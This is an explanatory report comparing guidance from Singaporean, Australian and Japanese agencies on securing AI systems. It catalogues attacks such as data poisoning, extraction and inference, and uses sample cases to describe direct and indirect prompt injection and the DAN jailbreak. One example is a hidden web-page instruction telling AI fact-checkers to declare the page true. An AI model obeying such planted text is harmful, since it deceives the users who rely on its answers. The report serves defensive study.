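# Guidance on securing AI systems from Singapore, Australia and Japan

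## Attacks on AI systems and the agencies that advise on them

Since 2023, government agencies in Singapore, Australia and Japan have published advice on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. Singapore's main texts are the *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). CSA has since added *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that plan steps and act through software tools with limited human involvement. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2023) first published a short introduction to AI for households and businesses. It later published papers on narrower topics, including one on AI supply chains that San Jose described in *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* (2025).

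Two Japanese bodies have written at length on the subject. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) is a catalogue now in its second edition. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026) after a public consultation. The text exists only in Japanese, but MIC gives its title in English as *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* in *Results of the public comment solicitation on the Guidelines on Technical Measures* (2026).

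AI systems face the same threats as other software. CSA's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) includes break-ins through the underlying infrastructure and outages at a cloud provider among these threats. But a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, rather than following rules that a programmer writes and others can read. An attacker can therefore also exploit the data the model learns from and the inputs it responds to. These additional attacks are called adversarial machine learning.

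CSA concludes that organisations should consider assessing the risks of AI systems more often than those of conventional systems, and that hardening the model alone is not enough. MIC recommends combining several controls, which are specific protective measures that someone can put in place and check. It says that even an organisation that adopts all the controls in the ministry's guidelines will find it hard to remove the causes of attack completely.

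### The main attacks

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. ASD gives the example of a model that learns to recognise objects from a large collection of pictures, which someone could alter to push the model towards wrong decisions. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes an already trained model give a wrong result. For example, markings on a road sign can cause a car's camera system to misread it.

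Extraction and inference attacks both work by querying a model. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries it repeatedly and uses the answers to build a copy. A competitor could imitate a paid translation service this way without breaking into its servers. For language models, MIC points to the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. Some services return these probabilities with the text, which makes copying easier.

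An inference attack tries to extract private information from a model's training data. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, describes the most common kind, membership inference, in which the attacker enters a person's details into the model and studies the output for signs that the person's record was in the training set. If a cancer clinic trained the model on its patients' records, a positive result would reveal the person's diagnosis. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) lists five other kinds of inference attack, some of which recover the training records themselves.

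Prompt injection is specific to language models. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any document it consults as one run of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. In a direct injection, the attacker types the manipulative text into the system. MIC illustrates this with a chatbot that reveals a confidential code name from its operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the result from a tool. MIC's example is a page with a hidden instruction for any AI fact-checker to declare the page true. The user who asks for the fact-check may never learn why the answer was false. MIC follows OWASP in counting "jailbreaking", which makes a model ignore its safety rules altogether, as a form of prompt injection.

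A denial-of-service attack makes a system slow, unavailable or too expensive to run. Attacking an ordinary website this way usually takes a large volume of traffic, but a few requests may be enough against a language model if each one requires an enormous amount of computation. MIC adds two variants. An attacker can keep the model busy with pointless output or tool calls to drive up the provider's bill, or use up the quota of requests that the provider has bought from the model's supplier.

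Supplier compromise can affect anything an organisation takes in from outside, including training data, finished models and software libraries. A company that downloads a free model may also download malware. CSA warns that model files can carry malware encoded in the parameters, the numbers that make up the model.

### Where they enter a customer assistant

Suppose an electricity company puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about bills. The company gets a language model from a supplier, trains it further on past customer conversations, and connects it to a store of tariff sheets and help articles. The assistant fetches documents from this store to help the model answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation.

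MIC describes how such a system handles a customer's question. The question first passes through a guardrail, a filter outside the model that checks what goes in or comes out. A coordinating program then fetches relevant documents, consults any connected systems and passes everything to the model. The model writes an answer, which a guardrail checks before the customer sees it. The attacks occur at different points in this process, and some occur long before the first customer uses the system.

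| Part of the assistant | Attack that enters there | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the supplier | Compromise of suppliers | The company installs hidden malicious code or behaviour |
| Past conversations used for training | Data poisoning | The assistant learns to recommend a fraudulent payment line |
| Documents in the store | Indirect prompt injection | A planted instruction changes the answers that honest customers get |
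| The customer's typed question | Direct prompt injection, denial of service | The assistant discloses internal documents, or stalls |
| A customer's photo of a meter | Evasion | The system reads a false figure |
| Answers collected over many queries | Extraction, inference | A rival copies the model, or a stranger learns whose complaints were in the training data |

MIC concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service because anyone who can type into the assistant can attempt them. Poisoning and extraction are harder, since the first requires prior access to the data and the second requires persistent access. The ministry tells readers to assess the potential harm in their own case, because it depends on what the application does and who can reach it.

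The Japanese agencies classify attacks on the document store differently. Japan AISI added "knowledge poisoning", the planting of false material in a store that the model draws on, to its second edition as a separate type. A month earlier, MIC had mentioned the same thing in a footnote as a possible form of data poisoning. The distinction matters in practice because the electricity company can delete a bad help article in a minute, but a model trained on bad conversations may need retraining.

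### Catalogues of attacks

Agencies draw on existing work for these lists, and CSA refers its readers to two outside collections. One of them, MITRE ATLAS, comes from the American non-profit MITRE and arranges attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, from reconnaissance to final damage. Its entries come from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. Prompt injection appears under four of the fourteen steps in the matrix that CSA reproduced in 2024, because an attacker can use it to get in, stay in, gain further privileges and avoid detection. Many of the other entries are conventional hacking techniques, which MITRE carried over from its older catalogue for ordinary computer systems.

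The best known of OWASP's lists is its Top 10 for applications built on large language models, which OWASP describes as intentionally incomplete. Its AI Exchange covers all kinds of AI and sorts threats by whether attacks occur during development, through normal use of the model, or against the running system.

Japan AISI arranges attacks in a third way, grouping twelve types by whether they target training, the model itself, its input or its output. For the second edition of its catalogue, the institute reviewed papers from four major security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) discusses the attacks in the first edition at greater length. Because the catalogue is built from research papers, it is useful for seeing which attacks are possible, and Japan AISI's *「AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響」に関する更新* recommends it for devising test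 scenarios. It is a poor guide to how often attacks happen, since an attack that needs physical access to a chip gets an entry just as prompt injection does.

### Three subjects that share a name

In this report, "AI security" means protecting AI systems. The term can also mean defending against people who use AI to attack something else, for instance by having a model write phishing emails. AI safety in the wider sense concerns harm from AI whether or not there is an attacker, and includes fairness, privacy and error.

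CSA's Guidelines deal with cybersecurity risks to AI systems. The document "does not seek to address AI safety", and it also leaves out "the misuse of AI in cyberattacks", disinformation and deepfake scams. CSA acknowledges that some of the recommended actions will overlap.

ASD is more likely to discuss attacks on AI systems alongside attacks that use AI. Its 2023 introduction lists data poisoning with AI-generated scams and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) covers attackers' use of AI. But in guidance on using AI for cyber defence, ASD (2026) also warns that a poorly designed AI system can give attackers new ways in if it has too much access or relies on untrusted inputs, which means that AI tools used for defence also need protecting.

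Japan's official definitions treat security as part of AI safety, and the definition MIC uses lists it alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. The two are also technically related, because training a model to refuse harmful requests helps it resist malicious instructions. MIC cautions that this may not be enough, since a determined attacker will phrase requests more cunningly than an ordinary user. Industry has also been confused about scope. In *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (2026), a working group of the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA), an industry body, admits that its early discussions were not meaningful because members had no firm model of what they were discussing. Its slides now put protecting AI, protecting with AI, AI safety and AI misuse in separate boxes.

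### The agencies and their powers

CSA has legal powers. According to its *Cybersecurity Act* page, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can investigate threats and incidents and designate critical information infrastructure, which means computer systems behind essential services. CSA counts eleven critical sectors, including energy and banking, and stresses that designations apply to specific systems, not to whole firms or sectors. According to LawPlayer's copy of the amended Act, the Commissioner's office has been named the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore since 31 October 2025.

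ASD is an intelligence agency in the Defence portfolio, and its functions include foreign signals intelligence and cyber security advice (ASD, *Who we are*). Its Australian Cyber Security Centre issues the public guidance. ASD says in *ASD's role in cyber security* (2024) that it is "not a government regulatory body". To encourage companies to contact ASD early, Australian law bars it from passing on what a company voluntarily reports about an incident for use in regulatory action against that company.

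MIC regulates telecommunications and broadcasting in Japan, and a cabinet decision of June 2025 assigned it to write the guidelines on generative AI and security. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is responsible for industrial policy. The two ministries jointly issue the *AI Guidelines for Business*, the general principles on which MIC's technical guidelines build. Japan AISI, a government body that brings together the relevant ministries and agencies, publishes guides and testing tools but no binding rules. The affiliation listed in Nimura (2025), *Trends and risk of AI and how to mitigate them*, indicates that some of its staff come from the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI.

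### Kinds of document

Even an agency with legal powers may choose not to use them for AI. CSA states that its Guidelines are not mandatory. It addresses them to system owners, the organisations that adopt an AI system and are responsible for it, whether or not they built the model. MIC likewise offers its guidelines as help in choosing reasonable measures, and says it does not intend them to settle who is responsible for a given threat.

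A co-sealed publication is a document that one agency leads and agencies from several countries issue jointly. A recent example is ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), ASD published it on 1 May with two American agencies and the cyber security authorities of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The seals show that the agencies agree on the advice, but they do not make it law in any of the five countries.

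Australia's *Information security manual*, a government control manual, is more exact. Each of its numbered controls is marked for the systems it suits, from non-classified up to top secret (ASD, *Using the Information security manual*, 2026). An organisation selects and tailors controls from this baseline, which ASD warns is not exhaustive. For example, ISM-2094, which ASD (2025) added, recommends that AI applications filter content to detect and block the exposure of sensitive data. An auditor can check for such a filter much more easily than for "awareness of AI risks".

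Committees at standards bodies negotiate the text of technical standards. Companies can adopt a standard voluntarily, but a contract or law can make it compulsory. OWASP reports contributing 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 50 pages to the standards that support the European Union's AI Act, so free community advice can gain legal weight. Laws bind the parties they name and carry penalties. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act places duties on the owners of designated systems. Those duties still apply when a system contains an AI model, but CSA's advice on securing the model is voluntary.

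## First joint advice, November 2023 to April 2024

Between November 2023 and April 2024, government agencies jointly issued three publications on AI security. British and American agencies led the first, on building AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) led the second, for organisations that use AI. The US National Security Agency (NSA) led the third, for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own computers. Agencies from Singapore and Japan joined the first two.

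### Guidelines for developers, November 2023

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which it co-led with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), at the end of November 2023. In a speech that June, NCSC head Lindy Cameron had warned about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after building them. The NCSC presented the guidelines as a way to address that problem.

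Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries signed the text. Six are from the Asia-Pacific: ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CSA, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and two Japanese bodies, the National center of Incident readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity (NISC) and the Cabinet Office's secretariat for science, technology and innovation policy.

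The agencies wrote mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name. The electricity company with the customer assistant would count as a provider, even though it got its model from a supplier. The agencies use "AI" to mean only machine learning, so the guidance does not cover systems built on hand-written rules.

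Customers can rarely see enough of a supplier's system to judge its risks, so the agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

The 17 guidelines set out security measures for each stage of a system's lifecycle, in four parts: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance.

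At the design stage, the provider first decides whether the task needs AI at all. It then models the threats by working out how someone might attack the system and how an attack would harm users, organisations and wider society. The provider considers these threats when choosing a model, and a simpler one may be better because it is easier to interpret. The agencies also advise treating any model file from outside as untrusted code. Loading such a file could let an attacker run commands on the provider's machines, so the provider should scan it and open it in isolation.

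During development, the provider should hold suppliers of models and data to the standards it applies to other software. For critical systems, it should have an alternative ready in case a supplier fails to meet those standards. It should record where the training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. It should also keep cryptographic hashes of the files, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. The agencies also ask providers to track technical debt, the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They expect AI projects to have a lot of it, because development is fast and the field lacks settled protocols.

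The deployment part deals mainly with theft and tampering. An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights (its parameters) or by querying it. Ordinary security measures protect the stored weights. The agencies recommend interface controls against copying by query, to detect and block attempts to extract confidential information. Before releasing a system, the provider should have testers deliberately attack it, a practice called red teaming. The provider should also assume that incidents will happen and plan for them, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

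Once the system is running, the provider should log inputs and watch its outputs for sudden and gradual changes. Changing the data, the model or even a prompt can alter how the system behaves, so the agencies suggest treating major updates like new versions. They also ask providers to let outside researchers look for vulnerabilities and report them.

*Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (SiliconANGLE, 2023) called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security precepts. That is fair for the advice on backups, access controls and supplier checks, but less fair for the advice to treat model files as code or to retest after changing a prompt, which few ordinary software checklists would have contained.

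Much of the text is hard to check, which is a bigger problem. A provider should be "confident" that AI suits the task and "understand" the value of its AI assets, but an auditor cannot easily test either. The agencies also do not rank the 17 guidelines, so a small company gets little help deciding where to start.

### Advice for organisations that use AI, January 2024

ASD released *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* on 24 January 2024. According to CSA's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), ASD worked with 14 other agencies from 10 countries. These were CISA, NSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from the United States; two agencies from New Zealand; one each from the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Israel, Norway and Sweden; CSA; and the two Japanese bodies that had signed in November. ASD's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* recommends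 the paper to medium and large organisations and tells them to apply it alongside the Essential Eight, ASD's list of basic security measures.

ASD describes five threats, beginning with data poisoning. It notes that an attacker can poison a model through feedback as well as training data. For example, if a system learns from users' ratings of its answers, false ratings can teach it the wrong behaviour.

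Under input manipulation, ASD covers prompt injection and adversarial examples, its term for evasion attacks. In its case study of prompt injection, users got ChatGPT to take on the identity of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character free of the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI tried to stop this, but users got around its fixes several times with new versions of the prompt. For evasion, ASD imagines a music-sharing service that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. Someone speeds up a protected song slightly, so that it passes the check but listeners still recognise it.

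The third threat is hallucination, in which a generative model produces false information. ASD's case study is a legal brief submitted to a New York court in 2023, which cited at least six cases that did not exist. The lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and said he had not known its content could be false. The fourth threat concerns privacy and intellectual property. A provider may train its model on whatever an organisation's staff type into it, and that information could then influence the model's answers to outsiders.

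The last threat ASD describes combines the extraction attack and the theft of training data. ASD illustrates the extraction attack with a competitor that copies an insurer's quotation model. In November 2023, researchers reported that ChatGPT disclosed training data, including personal information, at a much higher rate than normal when told to repeat a word forever. CISA's notice of the release (2024) lists a sixth threat, the re-identification of anonymised data, but ASD's text has no section on it.

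Hallucinations and leaks of confidential documents that staff enter into a system can occur without an attack. For a business that only uses a chatbot, these two problems are probably more pressing than data poisoning, which the business can do little to prevent.

ASD then asks organisations twelve questions. It does not sort them by whether an organisation hosts its own AI system or buys a service, but some of the advice can apply only to one or the other.

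| Subject | If the organisation hosts the system | If it buys a service |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Consider privacy-enhancing technologies for private data | Find out whether the vendor will train on the organisation's inputs, and what happens to its data when the contract ends |
| Access | Require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, including for training data; limit privileged accounts and disable inactive ones | Require the same authentication for staff who use the service |
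| Supply chain | Check where training and fine-tuning data come from | Prefer vendors that are open about development and testing |
| Monitoring | Log access to the training data, the host machines and the backups | Log inputs and outputs where the service allows it |
| Incidents | Keep backups of the model and its training data | Check the vendor's availability commitments and make sure the contract divides responsibilities |

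The remaining questions apply to both. ASD asks whether the organisation has adopted its own country's security framework, can try the system first, knows the system's limits and has qualified staff. It also asks about regular health checks to detect data drift, in which real-world data gradually diverges from the training data.

As one remedy for drift, ASD suggests updating the training data with data from normal use. Anyone who can use the system can contribute to that data, so this could also let an attacker poison the model. ASD does not link its suggestion to this risk. The November guidelines advise providers to check and clean user feedback before a model learns from it, so an organisation that follows ASD's suggestion would benefit from reading both documents.

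Outside experts welcomed the paper. In Dudley-Nicholson's *New rules warn of AI data poisoning, attacks and theft*, Simon Lucey of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning said the risks were real and advised choosing a transparent model, because it is often very hard to trace why an AI system made a mistake. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, called the paper a "great first step". ASD has since added a short list of instructions for staff to the top of the web version, which still includes the threats and the twelve questions. The list begins with a warning not to enter sensitive information without approval.

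### Advice for organisations that run AI systems, April 2024

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is much more technical. It expands on the last two parts of the November guidelines and draws on ASD's paper for some of its measures. NSA (2024) said in its press release that the advice was meant for owners of US national security systems and for defence companies that deploy AI from an outside developer. The advice best suits systems on an organisation's own premises or in a private cloud. It does not apply to organisations that only use an AI service deployed by someone else.

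NSA and its partners begin with the organisation's existing computer network, because that is where most organisations install AI systems. The person accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the AI system's security. The organisation should require the developer to provide a threat model and use it to find gaps in the boundary between the AI system and everything else. The model should run in a sandbox, such as a locked-down virtual machine, behind a firewall that admits only approved connections. The agencies also recommend a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network. In a major incident, staff should be able to cut all incoming connections to the model at once.

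Before moving a new model into this environment, staff should inspect it in a separate, secure development zone and scan it for malicious code. The agencies recommend using AI-specific scanners "if and when available", which suggests that such tools were still immature in 2024. Staff should also store hashes and encrypted copies of every release, so that they can confirm a model is unaltered or return to an earlier version.

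The strictest measures protect the model weights, which the agencies call "the essence of the AI system". Producing the weights takes expensive computing, large amounts of data and research, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit of all three. The agencies recommend keeping the weights in a protected vault, a separate restricted zone or a hardware security module (a device built to guard secrets such as encryption keys). Only a few privileged users should have access, and access should require two people acting together. The agencies also recommend switching off unneeded communication hardware and protecting against side-channel attacks, which pick up signals that a machine gives off as it works.

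These precautions make sense for a defence contractor with a secret model, but they would be expensive for most businesses. An organisation that runs an unmodified, freely downloadable model would gain little by hiding the weights, though it would still need to prevent tampering. An organisation that had trained such a model further on private data would have more to hide.

The third area is the application programming interface (API), through which other programs send requests to the model. The agencies advise organisations to check who is making each request and what they are allowed to do, encrypt the connection, and return no more data than the task requires. For a language model, limiting the data could mean leaving out the word probabilities that MIC later warned about. The agencies also advise watching for rapid or repetitive requests, which can be a sign of an automated attack.

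The joint advice recommends validating and cleaning all inputs to reduce the risk of prompt injection. This works well when an input has a fixed format, such as a date or an account number. It is much less reliable for a language model, because a malicious instruction can be an ordinary sentence.

Many of the recommendations cite a numbered item in the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommend to all organisations. This makes the advice easier to check than the November guidelines, at least for American organisations that already use the goals.

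### Who writes and who signs

Agencies describe their part in the November document differently. CSA's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) calls it a UK-led product that 23 agencies "endorsed", and the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) gives a similar account. CISA (2023) uses the word "co-sealed". According to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation that follows software law, NISC announced that it had signed the document, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had prepared with CISA and others.

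The document names all 23 agencies as publishers and does not identify who wrote which part. Its acknowledgements list 17 outside contributors, all based in the United States or Britain, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Work from the Asia-Pacific appears mainly in the notes and reading list, which include Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit, ASD's introduction to AI and a METI guide to listing software components. Singapore and Japan may have influenced the text in private, but the published version contains little evidence of it.

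ASD led the work on *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. The *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* is less exact about the agency's role in joint products generally, stating that it "contributed to or led" a wide range of them.

The November guidelines are non-binding, as Satter and Bartz reported in *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, although a senior US official described them as the first detailed international agreement on protecting AI from rogue actors. The agencies provide the text "as is" and accept no liability for its use, except where the law requires it. They do not promise to adopt it at home or to check whether anyone follows it. A company in Singapore can ignore the guidelines without breaking any rule, and CSA can still give different advice.

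The guidelines have had influence because others reuse them. NISC published a provisional Japanese translation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) is a version of them in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. ASD's January paper advises organisations to consider whether an AI system follows the guidelines before adopting it, which gives vendors a commercial reason to read them. CSA drew on them for its own guidelines in October 2024, according to CRN Asia's *Singapore unveils guidelines to secure AI systems*.

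The April document had fewer signatories. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) names seven agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The focus on defence may explain why Singapore and Japan did not take part. Organisations there can still use the advice, since NSA allows anyone to share it, but without their own government's endorsement.

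### Systems that answer but seldom act

All three documents mostly assume that an AI system receives an input and returns an output. Such a system causes harm when someone relies on a wrong answer, or when an answer reveals something confidential. An AI agent can cause harm more directly, by deleting a file or sending a payment.

The November guidelines have one item on AI components that "trigger actions", such as amending files or sending output to other systems. The agencies advise providers to restrict the possible actions appropriately and add fail-safes if necessary, but do not explain which restrictions are appropriate or when a person should approve an action. In the April document, NSA and its partners recommend keeping a human involved when an organisation deploys updates or automates its security response. They do not discuss human approval for actions by the AI system being protected.

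The documents treat least privilege similarly. Under this principle, a person, program or agent gets only the access its task requires. ASD applies it to the accounts that can access a model and its training data, and the November guidelines apply it to people's use of a system's functions. An organisation using an agent also has to decide which files, accounts and tools the agent can access. The November guidelines touch on this by asking providers to manage what data an AI system can access, but they give no method.

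The three documents give little attention to prompt injection, even though it is very hard to fix. The November guidelines mention it once, as an example, and in ASD's case study users type the malicious prompt themselves. None of the documents discusses indirect prompt injection or retrieval-augmented generation. The electricity company would find plenty of advice on protecting its training data, but nothing specific about an instruction hidden in one of its help articles.

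Later documents began to fill these gaps. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The joint guide of May 2026 is about AI agents, and A&O Shearman note that it addresses both the organisations that design and develop them and those that deploy and operate them.

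## Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide, October 2024

CSA launched its own guidance at the Singapore International Cyber Week conference on 15 October 2024. The guidance is for system owners, who may not have built any part of their systems themselves, whereas the joint guidelines of November 2023 were mainly for providers.

### Principles in one document, controls in the other

The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* give fourteen pieces of advice, most of them a paragraph long, and recommend starting with a risk assessment. In its *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA called them "evergreen principles", meaning advice that should hold as attacks and products change. The guidelines don't require specific controls. Controls are listed in the *Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, which CSA compiled with AI and cybersecurity practitioners and expects to revise.

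Specific controls go out of date faster than general principles. "Monitor the inputs" will probably be sound advice for as long as people can type into AI systems, but a filter that catches this year's malicious prompts may miss next year's. Because the controls are in a separate document, CSA can recommend a new filter without revising the principle.

Loh Chee Keong, CSA's lead consultant for AI security, described the Guidelines and Companion Guide to practitioners in a January 2025 talk, *Securing AI systems: An overview and the lifecycle approach*. He counted 51 "treatment controls" in the Companion Guide and said it was for decision makers, developers and cybersecurity teams. His descriptions of earlier documents suggest what CSA thought they lacked. He described the British-led guidelines as high-level principles for providers and developers, and NSA's advice as fairly specific about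 deployment but less so about development.

Both documents are voluntary, though CSA strongly encourages owners to consider the principles. CSA describes the Companion Guide as "not mandatory, prescriptive, or exhaustive", so owners do not have to adopt its 51 controls, which may not cover every risk.

CSA promised to maintain both documents as "living resources". It has since extended them with an addendum on AI agents, but its page for the addendum still dates the two original documents to October 2024. The catalogue of controls may therefore not cover attacks discovered since then.

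### The four-step risk assessment

CSA starts with a risk assessment because it considers AI systems too varied for a single security plan. The OECD, which catalogues national AI policies, describes this assessment as the basis of the whole framework.

In the first step, the owner works out what could go wrong. It can use its existing method for assessing business risks, or CSA's guides to threat modelling and to risk assessment for critical information infrastructure. The electricity company with the customer assistant might list an instruction hidden in a help article, a flood of questions that are expensive to answer, and a stranger extracting other customers' complaints.

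The second step is to rank these risks by their level, their impact and the resources available to deal with them. CSA provides no scale or formula. A company may reasonably fix a moderate risk now if the fix needs few resources, and schedule one that needs more for later. In the third step, the owner chooses controls, for instance from the Companion Guide, and puts them in place across the system's life. Finally, the owner evaluates the residual risk, which remains once the controls are working, and decides whether to accept it or reduce it further.

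According to Loh, an organisation's existing risk framework can cover every step except the third. A bank that already has such a framework can therefore adopt the method with little extra work. A small firm without one gets much less help, because the Companion Guide mainly supplies the controls, and the firm must find its own way to rank risks and judge the risk that remains.

Existing frameworks may also need some adjustment. Loh pointed out that AI behaviour can be probabilistic, which makes results hard to predict or reproduce. The assistant may refuse a malicious request nine times and comply on the tenth, so the electricity company would do better to estimate how often an attack succeeds than to record a single pass or fail. CSA suggests supplementing the assessments with continuous monitoring.

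CSA does not specify who may accept a residual risk. This is a gap because a manager who wants to launch an AI assistant next month has a reason to call the risk acceptable. A company can close the gap by giving the decision to someone who would be held responsible for any damage.

### Fourteen guidelines in five stages

The Guidelines cover five stages: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. The first four match the four parts of the November 2023 guidelines, and CSA added the last. CSA expects owners to repeat planning, development and deployment many times while they build a system.

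Under the two planning guidelines, the owner trains everyone involved, including senior leaders, in the security risks of AI (1.1) and assesses the risks of the proposed system (1.2). Both are ordinary security practices applied to AI. At the launch event, CSA's Stanley Tsang acknowledged a gap between AI practitioners and cybersecurity experts, according to Lo in *AI and Cybersecurity*. Someone who trains models may never have handled a break-in, and a network specialist may not know that a help article can carry instructions to a language model.

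The development stage begins with the supply chain (2.1), which for CSA includes training data, models, software libraries and the interfaces that connect them. The owner should hold suppliers to security policies and international standards, or manage the risk another way. CSA suggests checking code, consulting databases of known vulnerabilities and asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. These checks suit libraries better than models, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way a programmer reads code. At the same meeting where Loh spoke, Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads OWASP's Singapore chapter, asked how anyone evaluates whether a model from Hugging Face, a public repository, is trustworthy. Wong also told buyers of closed models that they were "at the mercy" of the vendor.

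Choosing a model with security in mind (2.2) is the guideline most specific to AI. The owner weighs how complex the model is, how well people can explain its results and how sensitive its training data are. The electricity company might find that half its customers' questions need only a simple classifier that picks one of 200 prewritten answers. An attacker could still make the classifier pick the wrong answer, but could not make it reveal an internal document.

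Under guideline 2.3, the owner identifies and protects its AI assets. CSA extends the usual inventory of computers and data to models, prompts, logs and assessments, and asks for version control so that staff can tell which prompt was in use when something went wrong. Guideline 2.4 applies conventional controls to the development environment: limited access, activity logging, separate environments and secure default settings. The reasons for these controls are partly new, since an intruder could poison the training data as well as steal it.

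At deployment, the owner applies the same measures to the live system and adds firewalls (3.1). It also prepares plans to respond to incidents, escalate them and repair the damage (3.2). CSA's examples of incidents range from a malfunctioning chatbot to the disruption of critical infrastructure. A manipulated answer may look like an ordinary mistake, so the plan should specify when to refer a strange answer to the security team. Lo reports that Tsang wanted organisations to have clear mitigation and recovery plans before they introduce AI widely.

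In the last deployment guideline (3.3), CSA calls it "a good practice" to release a system only after appropriate security checks. CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is more specific and mentions benchmarking and red teaming. A news report on Magzter, a digital newsstand, put the advice more strongly still and said CSA urged businesses to test rigorously and regularly, with prompt injection as the example. The fourteen guidelines refer to input manipulation and to crafted inputs that trick a system, but they do not use the term "prompt injection", so an owner who wants to know what to test for has to look elsewhere.

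Once the system is running, the owner monitors its inputs (4.1). CSA notes that an outside provider might not log prompts, for privacy reasons, and suggests that owners "may wish" to log them themselves. If the electricity company does so, it takes on a new duty of care, because the logs will contain the account numbers and complaints that customers type into the assistant.

Monitoring outputs and behaviour (4.2) matters more for AI than for most software, since a model can get worse without anyone changing it. The owner looks for signs of intrusion, compromise or data drift by comparing the system with its normal behaviour, which CSA leaves the owner to define. The electricity company could count how many answers contain a payment number and investigate if an unfamiliar number appears.

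Guideline 4.3 covers updates and continuous learning, where a model keeps training on new data while in use. The owner should consider the risks of each change to the data or the model. CSA does not rule out learning from users, whereas Wong told his audience not to let users train the model. Wong's rule is safer for a public chatbot, because users could poison the model through their feedback.

The owner should also give users a way to report findings of concern (4.4). Software companies already run such schemes for security researchers. With an AI system, the first report may come from a customer who has only received an odd answer, so the form should not require technical details.

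At the end of the system's life, the owner disposes of the data and the model securely (5.1). A model trained on confidential records can reveal some of them under an inference attack, so the electricity company would have to destroy both the customer conversations and the model it trained on them.

### From risk to control: a retrieval chatbot

The Companion Guide turns these principles into checklists, one for each lifecycle stage. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024), a law firm's summary of the consultation draft, adds that the guide includes a detailed walkthrough and examples of controls in use. The controls are numbered to match the Guidelines, so control 2.1.2 belongs to guideline 2.1 on the supply chain. CSA refers readers to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's lists for the attacks behind each risk.

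Loh demonstrated the method on a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, the same design as the electricity company's assistant. The team first assesses the risks, which include prompt injection, a compromised supplier and denial of service. It then works through a table of controls with columns for "Yes", "No" and "NA" (not applicable), noting how it has applied each one. Some notes refer to the chatbot's model card, a short document recording where the model and data came from and how the team tested them.

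Loh showed five of the 51 controls. His slides include no ratings of the remaining risk, consistent with his advice that organisations use their own frameworks for that step. The last column below gives the inferred risk that each control would leave.

| Risk | Control | What the chatbot team did | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised supplier | 2.1.2: use trusted sources for data, models and libraries | Subscribed through a trusted cloud provider and took documents from official websites | An attacker alters a page on one of those websites |
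| Prompt injection | 2.2.3: consider model hardening | Wrote a system prompt that limits what the model may answer | The model follows the attacker's text instead |
| Prompt injection | 3.3.2: benchmark and test models before use | Tried standard queries, problematic inputs and complex questions on the chatbot's subject | An attacker finds wording that the team did not try |
| Prompt injection | 4.1.1: monitor inputs for attacks | Put a gateway in front of the model to detect and filter malicious prompts | A malicious request looks like an ordinary question |
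| Injection that passes the filters | 4.2.2: have people check outputs where viable | Had the system manager review the logs regularly | The user has already read the answer |

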